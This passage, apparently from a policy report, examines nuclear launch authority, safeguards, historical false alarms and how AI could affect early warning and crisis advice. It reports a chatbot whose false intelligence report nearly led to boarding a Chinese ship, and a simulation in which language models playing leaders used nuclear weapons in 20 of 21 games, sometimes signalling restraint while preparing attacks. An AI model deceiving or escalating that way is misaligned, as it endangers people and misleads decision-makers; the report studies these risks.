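Presidents have also refused to let allies limit their freedom to order a nuclear launch. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked Truman for a written promise to consult Britain before using atomic weapons, but Truman agreed only to state that he wished to keep Attlee informed. In 1962 the United States and Britain promised to consult NATO "if time permits".

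These arguments support sole authority much better for retaliation than for first use. When no missiles are on the way, there is usually time to consult. Requiring the consent of two elected officials would also preserve civilian control. The strongest remaining argument for letting one person order first use is deterrence, especially the promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend allies against a conventional attack. Allies might trust that promise less if Congress could block it, though they also have to trust whoever is president.

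Giving one person the decision also gives great influence to whoever informs that person, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out. A president with eight minutes to decide would have little chance to check the warning officers' reports or think of an option the military had not prepared.

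## What do the safeguards on a launch fail to catch?

Most safeguards on American nuclear weapons protect against accidents, thieves and disobedient crews. Few test whether the warning that reaches the president is true.

### What each safeguard prevents

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, sets the goal that a weapon always detonates on its target when the president authorises it and never detonates at any other time.

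Some safeguards are inside the warhead. Two switches, called stronglinks, keep electricity away from the detonators until each receives its own pattern of pulses. A person has to enter one of the patterns, because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The other usually comes from a device that senses the warhead's flight path. Parts called weaklinks fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon inoperable. The design standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

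Other safeguards limit who can handle or fire a weapon. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. The department checks their backgrounds, health and records beforehand and reassesses them periodically. Coded locks, which the U.S. Air Force calls permissive action links, stop anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves unchecked |
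|---|---|---|
| Stronglinks and weaklinks | A nuclear explosion in a fire, crash or lightning strike | Any deliberate launch |
| Two-person rule | One person misusing a weapon | A genuine order that both people obey |
| Coded locks | A crew or thief firing without permission | A launch by a crew that has received the codes |
| Authentication codes | An impostor ordering a launch | A real president who is mistaken or reckless |
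| Two kinds of sensor | A false warning from a fault in one kind | A harmless rocket that both kinds detect |

The checks on people and weapons do not stop a president's order that is unwise or based on a false report. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that explodes on such an order has worked properly. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* cites General Milley as saying that the conference with advisers before a launch would ensure the president was "fully informed". But the advisers would know little more about an incoming attack than the warning system had reported.

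### How officers check a warning

The main test of a warning is to compare satellite and radar data, a method officially called "dual phenomenology" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

Officers then judge the result in up to three conferences, as described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate. Duty officers at the command posts hold the first. If the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, sees a possible threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, join a second conference. The third includes the president.

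Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America, or about two a week, along with 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms reached the second level and none reached the third.

Real objects set off two of those four alarms. On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body registered on radar as a missile. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, got a call at four in the morning reporting a launch off the coast of Oregon. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two alarms came from NORAD's computers.

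### The computer alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. In a memo forwarded in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. Officers at other command posts received sensor data directly, so they noticed the contradiction within a minute. A second-level conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

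By then, ten fighters had taken off. The president's emergency command aircraft had also taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the archive calls that account a distortion. Software for testing the computers had somehow sent its data to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

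Accounts also differ on other details. A different National Security Archive summary states that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown wrote his memo in the same month as the incident, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

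The next computer alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when screens at the bomber headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screens in Nebraska cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Screens at the Pentagon began to show submarine-launched missiles.

The cause was a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's assessments to other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the messages they were sending.

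Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers followed no pattern and differed between posts. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the system the same way to find the fault, and the false warnings sent bomber crews back to their aircraft.

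Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added a display of outgoing messages, and built a separate site for testing software. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, put the cost of the repairs after the 1979 and 1980 alarms at more than $16 million.

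One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later said that Odom woke him at 3 a.m. and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of the call better, because that alarm began at about 2:30 a.m. in Washington.

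Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) found that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The senators were probably right about a launch, because no alarm led to a conference with the president. GAO worried about the steps that come before such a conference, such as starting bomber engines, which the Soviet Union might have noticed. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could respond to an American alert with one of their own, and an official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

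### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported an American missile launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had detected sunlight. It viewed the missile fields in Montana at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected light out of its sensors. That night the sun, the missile fields and the satellite were in line, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensors.

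The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and neither the radars nor the telescopes confirmed the launches. The alarm cannot have lasted much more than half an hour, because the missiles would have landed by then and the absence of explosions would have shown that there was no attack. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle.

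Horowitz argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The alert went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order nor prevent a launch. At most, Podvig says, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

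Chatham House also says that Petrov's report helped to avoid the preliminary command. That is easier to defend than the claim that he saved the world, and it still matters because the command would have removed one barrier to a launch. Podvig's argument also depends on the assumption that frightened leaders would have followed their procedures. Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, according to a BBC interview cited in a National Security Archive document.

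On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar crew detected a rocket off Norway that was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch to more than 30 countries, including Russia, but nobody had told the radar crew. The alarm ended when officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

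President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Podvig rated the danger at three out of ten in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Accounts of how long the alarm lasted range from a few minutes to half an hour. Ten years after the incident, PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* noted that Russia had never officially disclosed the details.

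Comparing sensors exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 because the faults lay in the computers. It would have helped less in 1995, when the radar had correctly detected a rocket and a satellite might have confirmed it. The crew needed Norway's letter announcing the launch, which had not reached them.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, then a million days would include about one attack and 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

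If the daily chance of an attack is one in 1,000, a million days would bring 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. There would still be about 100 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real would be 990/1,090, or about 91 percent. In general, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
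|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

The equipment is identical in every row, so officers who would dismiss a false alarm from a faulty chip in a quiet month could believe the same alarm in a crisis. In the earlier model of preemption, leaders with a threshold of 20 percent would have no reason to strike after an alarm in the second row but would have one in the third.

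Leaders also have to guess *p*. If they think it is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, they will think an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real when the true probability is 9 percent. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because armed forces hold exercises, test missiles and jam each other's equipment. If false alarms became ten times as common, the probability in the last row would fall from 91 percent to about 50 percent.

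The political scientist Scott Sagan has made a similar argument about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thinks officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if tensions had been higher or the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time. The calm response to those alarms is therefore weak evidence of how officers would react in a crisis.

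Even if 91 percent of alarms are real, about one in 11 is false, which is a strong reason to wait for more evidence. In 1979, Odom opposed a plan to fire land-based missiles on electronic warning, arguing that the systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, according to the National Security Archive (2019). He added that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

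### What AI could improve

Besides detecting a launch sooner, AI could reduce false alarms, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). A program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, or recognise readings that suggest a broken sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence.

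Such tools might have helped in 1983, if they had been trained to recognize sunlit clouds from that angle. The other alarms needed simpler remedies. NORAD fixed the 1980 problem by changing a message format, and giving the radar station a list of announced launches would have been enough to prevent the 1995 alarm.

Even a better warning system would give mostly false alarms in quiet times. If AI cut false alarms to one day in 100,000 and the daily chance of an attack was one in a million, an alarm would be about 9 percent likely to be real, up from 1 percent. In a crisis, with a daily chance of attack of one in 1,000, that likelihood would rise from 91 to 99 percent.

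Developers would also struggle to prove they had achieved this. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives a false alarm on no more than one day in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 days of data without a false alarm, or roughly 820 years from a single sensor.

### What AI could make worse

The false alarm of November 1979 shows a danger of training early-warning software on simulated attacks. NORAD's screens that day showed a simulated attack designed to look realistic. A program trained on similar simulations might have classified it as real with high confidence, unless it also checked the data against the sensors.

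Horowitz warns that enemies or third parties might hack early-warning software or feed it false signals. An enemy could hide an attack this way. Repeated false alarms might also make officers slow to react to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised that problem in 1980, when they asked whether the confused command posts could have handled a real attack that followed the stray data.

The most serious risk may be that AI creates errors common to both satellites and radars. Suppose each system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If their faults are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even if the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm from both is about 99 percent likely to be real. But if one in 100 false satellite alarms also appears on radar, that likelihood falls to about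 50 percent.

If one program interprets both satellite and radar data, a flaw in its training might lead it to misread both in the same way, and officers would mistake a single error for two independent confirmations. If the program also merged the data before anyone saw them, officers could no longer check the sensors directly, as they did to expose the false attacks in 1979 and 1980. Using separate programs for each kind of sensor and showing officers the original readings would reduce the risk but take somewhat longer.

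AI also does little to explain why someone has launched a rocket. Agahi points out that a system good at detecting launches may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a threat. Officers may lack that context too, as the Russian radar crew did in 1995, and relying more on the system may make them less likely to look for it.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check of how well nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that cover AI, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but AI may undermine both assumptions.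 Few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations, so experts in either field could miss a weakness where the two meet.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US defence authorisation act for 2022 required the Pentagon to have independent reviewers examine nuclear weapons, their command system and the network that assesses missile warnings. The review was meant to keep cyberattacks and other problems from leading to unauthorised or inadvertent use of the weapons. The Biden administration endorsed it in 2022. Congress separately requires an annual assessment of how well the command system could withstand cyberattacks.

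The Pentagon has also added cybersecurity to its basic standards for nuclear weapons. Those standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

The US review covers the warning network, so it could catch some false warnings. Congress's later policy statement on AI, in the defence act for 2025, says AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. It lists the working of the weapons, the checking of orders and the human actions needed to carry out a launch, but not early warning, where a mistake could lead a president to give a valid launch order.

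Reviewers could begin by testing a new system on the known false alarms. They could feed it a simulated attack like the one in 1979, random numbers like those of 1980, or data from a research rocket that resembles a Trident, and see whether it reports an attack. They could also repeat each test after telling the system that a war is about to begin.

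## What does AI do to the judgement of those who advise and decide?

The tests proposed for warning systems would leave out much of the information a president receives in a crisis. Satellites and radars can detect a missile launch, but the president relies on intelligence reports to judge what an enemy intends, where its launchers are heading or what its ships are carrying. American analysts now use AI to prepare some of these reports.

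### From a chatbot to the president

AI output can reach a president who never uses AI. An analyst might write a report based on a chatbot's search of intercepted messages for signs that a rival is preparing to attack. A commander's staff reads the report along with dozens of others and recommends putting forces on alert. An official then summarizes the recommendation in a few sentences for the president.

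Doubts about intelligence can disappear at each step between the analyst and the president. The analyst may know that an AI's answer depends on one garbled intercept, but the commander's staff see only a finished report, and the president may hear only that intelligence points to an attack. If the staff also use AI to summarise their reading, the summary may leave out a caveat that the report included.

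Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, once ran Project Maven, which brought AI into the Pentagon's analysis of drone video. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped their view of events. Protecting the official command system would not prevent this, because so many other systems feed into it. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and far more ordinary sensors and networks connect, or could connect, to them.

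Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would help only if everyone who rewrote an assessment kept the disclosure. It would also miss assessments that were written for other purposes and later used in nuclear planning, as Shanahan expects some will be.

False material can also reach a leader directly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. When a president sees a false image on a phone, analysts can't correct it before it makes an impression.

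### AI in US nuclear operations

The public record suggests that the Pentagon has not made nuclear uses of AI a priority. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that such uses were "clearly taking a back seat". Work continues in some areas, such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack, but the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

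In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Kristensen and Korda believe that many of these systems already use AI, but mainly for supporting tasks such as predicting maintenance needs, and Shanahan may not be counting such uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees benefits in using AI for this kind of maintenance and for operational planning, but also risks inherent in machine learning.

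Strategic Command wants to use more AI. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that humans would keep the authority to decide.

Scharre and Depp's judgement is reassuring about launch systems but not about advice, because a president's understanding of a crisis begins with intelligence analysis. The Pentagon is also adopting AI quickly in this area. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", with AI support for decisions from campaign planning to individual strikes.

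### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

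An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence.

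The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

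People caught the error, but nobody has publicly explained what prompted them to check. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN did not report exactly how the analyst used AI or how the mistake was discovered. If a routine check found it, the same check would probably catch the next one, but if an officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

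CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot, although a former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information on the ship originated, responded to CNN, so the story rests on four people whom outsiders cannot question.

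The claim that the incident almost started a war is one source's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, and even an exchange of fire at sea would have been far from nuclear use. But the false report concerned a nuclear-armed country, and aircraft took off in response to it.

The officers who identified NORAD's 1979 attack warning as false could check it against data straight from the sensors. Someone reading a finished intelligence report usually has no comparable data to check it against. In this case, the chatbot had also mixed public and secret information, so a reader might have assumed that intercepts confirmed what was only a guess about the manifest. If a false report goes into a database that other analysts search with AI, a second chatbot may repeat its claim, and a commander may mistake the two reports for independent evidence.

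Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargaming research at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that even before chatbots, bad analysts never questioned where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see the data behind it.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the US military's AI failures. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they want to keep intelligence reports containing AI errors from circulating, especially any that could prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. This would be hard to enforce at present, because CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the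 systems' output.

### The school in Minab

The senators also asked about an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces hit over 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to the strike. Military Times cites sources who told CNN that, according to preliminary findings, Central Command took the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. If so, the strike might have happened without AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school, and that it is not publicly known whether commanders used an optional extra vetting step. Palantir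 says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. When Military Times published its article, officials had still not answered questions about whether a human had verified the target.

Palantir has since changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating. This could catch some outdated records, but only if someone has recorded the newer information where the software can find it.

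### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries weigh advice from AI in a military task. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received a recommendation that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. They could then change their answer.

The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly tested.

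This is a concern for a military that is quickly giving AI tools to many people, because a short course could move officers from mild distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were ordinary members of the public who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, and a trained officer with a reputation at stake might check more carefully.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in a laboratory what people do when a computer is wrong and the evidence against it is in plain view. They had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others with only the gauges. They told the students that the gauges were completely reliable and the aid was not.

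When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

If an analyst, a staff officer and a presidential adviser each accepted a false claim as often as those students did, and judged independently, all three would accept it about 27 percent of the time (0.65³). Professionals may do better than students, but the students could see the gauges. An adviser reading a summary often cannot see the evidence that contradicts it, and may assume that someone else has already checked.

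Trusting a machine can reduce errors. If an aid is right 90 percent of the time and an officer working alone is right 80 percent of the time, the officer will make half as many errors by always following the aid. But the officer will then catch none of the aid's errors, and one of them might concern a nuclear attack.

There is some evidence that this happens in war as well as in the laboratory. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas, even though it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. People would examine a nuclear decision more carefully than one name on a long list, but they might not examine the reports behind that decision any more carefully.

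### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. One state had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

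Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model was told that the escalation was unintended.

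AI Frontiers reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of 21. Payne describes strategic nuclear strikes as rare, so most of this use fell short of all-out attack. Threats led opponents to escalate in return more often than to comply. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though some reduced their level of violence.

The 95 percent figure comes from a game in which Payne asked the models to act as leaders, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot would advise a president to launch. A model that readily picks an action in a game might answer a request for advice with a list of risks. Every game also had a winner, so a player who backed down lost, whereas real leaders can accept a compromise that leaves both countries intact. The models may have treated the exercise as fiction, in which using nuclear weapons harms nobody.

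The tournament also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with more capable ones, which may behave differently.

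The effect of a deadline may be the most useful result for judging AI advice. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but most of the timed ones. One model looked passive without a deadline but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at one.

A defence ministry that tested an AI adviser only in calm, open-ended scenarios could therefore get a misleading picture of its advice in a crisis. An official who wrote that the country had an hour left to avoid defeat might also get a more aggressive answer than a colleague who left that out, and neither would necessarily realise why the answers differed.

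AI Frontiers dismisses the fear that a leader would simply obey such a system, arguing that politicians are confident in their own judgement and that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". A president is unlikely to order a nuclear strike against personal instinct just because a chatbot recommended it. But the false report about the Chinese ship set a military operation in motion without anyone knowingly deferring to a chatbot, since its readers thought they were trusting an intelligence report. A leader might also accept AI advice too easily when it supports what they already want to do.

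AI Frontiers accepts much of this, and expects overconfident humans to cause more miscalculation than machine errors will. It notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas raised in a crisis. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous American proposals came in the frantic early days, and officials had time to discard them. An AI tool that produced a polished plan within minutes could strongly influence leaders simply because its plan came first.

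### When the facts are right

Even accurate information can contribute to a bad decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying ordinary weaknesses in human judgement. One is "psychic numbing", in which feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. Another is limited attention. In a crisis, the goal of saving troops or ending a war can draw attention away from consequences that are harder to picture, such as famine and the collapse of health care.

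Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner, with no more American troops killed. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill two million. Later, participants saw both strikes together and chose again.

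| Options besides the ground war | Support for killing 100,000 | Support for killing 2 million | Support for any nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the smaller strike | 31.6% | not offered | 31.6% |
| Only the larger strike | not offered | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Both strikes | about 35% | 5.1% | 40% |

When people saw only one strike, a death toll 20 times as high reduced support by four percentage points, which Slovic and Lin attribute to numbing. Support for the larger strike fell sharply once people could compare the two, but that does not prove they had grasped what two million deaths mean. Both strikes would end the war, so anyone willing to use a nuclear weapon had a reason to prefer the one that killed fewer people.

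The rise in total support to 40 percent is harder to justify. The smaller strike looked moderate beside the larger one, though nothing about it had changed. Whoever draws up a president's options can therefore influence the choice without misstating any facts. Slovic and Lin worry about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis. AI planning tools could add to the problem by making it quick to draft new options that each look restrained compared with the last.

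In another hypothetical example, AI correctly detects mobile launchers on the move during a military exercise, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of attack. The launchers might only be dispersing for safety, but if such reports arrived faster than anyone could discuss them, the official might act on the first frightening interpretation.

The experiment did not involve AI, so it cannot show how much AI would worsen these biases. Its participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, not a president with advisers. But the experiment does show that correcting factual errors, the aim of most proposals for safer military AI, would leave some dangerous influences on judgement in place.

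### Could good tools buy time?

People misread rivals, forget evidence and fix on one idea even without software, and these same weaknesses are a reason to want better tools. An AI system could search for evidence against the prevailing view, or always show the expected deaths from each option next to the consequences of waiting. In the case of the Chinese ship, a tool that traced each claim to the original manifest might have exposed the mistake before anyone circulated the report.

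Specialists see some stabilising uses for AI. Shanahan lists better early warning, a clearer picture of events, and help in verifying arms control agreements. But he thinks the dangers of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing people's role in them probably outweigh these benefits. Horowitz says awareness of AI's risks might make leaders more careful about where they rely on it.

Whether a tool corrects human error depends partly on whether people keep checking. Suppose an officer misses 20 percent of false reports and a checking tool also misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent get past both. If the officer stops examining reports the tool has approved, 20 percent get through, as many as if the officer had worked alone. Officers could record their own judgement before seeing the tool's result, which would keep the two checks more independent but take longer.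 Using the same model to write and check a report would also undermine that independence.

The argument about time depends on what people do with the minutes they save. If a president has eight minutes to respond to incoming missiles and software cuts the briefing from five minutes to two, the time left for questions and thought rises from three minutes to six. But commanders may instead use faster analysis to act sooner, especially if they expect the enemy to do the same. In the case of the Chinese ship, AI saved the analyst time researching and writing the report, but the military had aircraft in the air before anyone had checked the report properly.

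## Would any state let a machine launch nuclear weapons?

People gave every order in the operation against the Chinese ship, so they could also cancel it. If a machine could launch nuclear weapons by itself, people might not have that chance. The Soviet Union nevertheless built a launch system that was nearly autonomous, and North Korea has a law that promises automatic nuclear retaliation.

### Retaliation without leaders

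A country with many surviving missiles still cannot retaliate if nobody is left to give the order. Suppose an attacker thinks a surprise strike on the enemy's capital has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone with authority to launch. The attacker would then put the chance of retaliation at 70 percent at most. A system that could launch without the leaders might raise that to nearly 100 percent, so the attacker would gain much less by trying to kill them.

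Pre-delegation serves the same purpose, but it relies on officers who may hesitate, disobey or fire too soon. A machine would follow its program, even if retaliation could no longer save anyone.

Some Americans want such a system too. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue in two essays, cited in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), that the United States needs one to deter an attack on Washington. They worry that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. But American submarines at sea could retaliate hours later, on a successor's orders if necessary. The argument is stronger for a country with no submarines on patrol and a single leader whom its enemies openly plan to kill. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think automated launch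 might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

### Perimeter

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, worked. Once someone had activated it, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If it didn't, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

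In Horowitz's slightly different account, Perimeter alerted the General Staff and waited for a response. If none came, it transferred authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. The difference matters because an official given authority can decide to wait, while a commander given an order has a duty to obey it. Experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system, which may still be active in some form.

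In both accounts, Perimeter was safer than a machine that launches on warning. It required both a nuclear explosion, which sunlight on clouds or a research rocket could not imitate, and a broken link to the leadership. Either might happen by accident, but both would rarely happen together. The main exception would be a single event that caused both, such as the accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead near a command centre.

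Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch early. A leader who expects retaliation to happen anyway can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But this benefit depends on the leader trusting the system, and on contact with Moscow not being lost for a reason other than an attack while the system is active.

### North Korea's law and Russia's torpedo

North Korea's parliament passed a law in September 2022 that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

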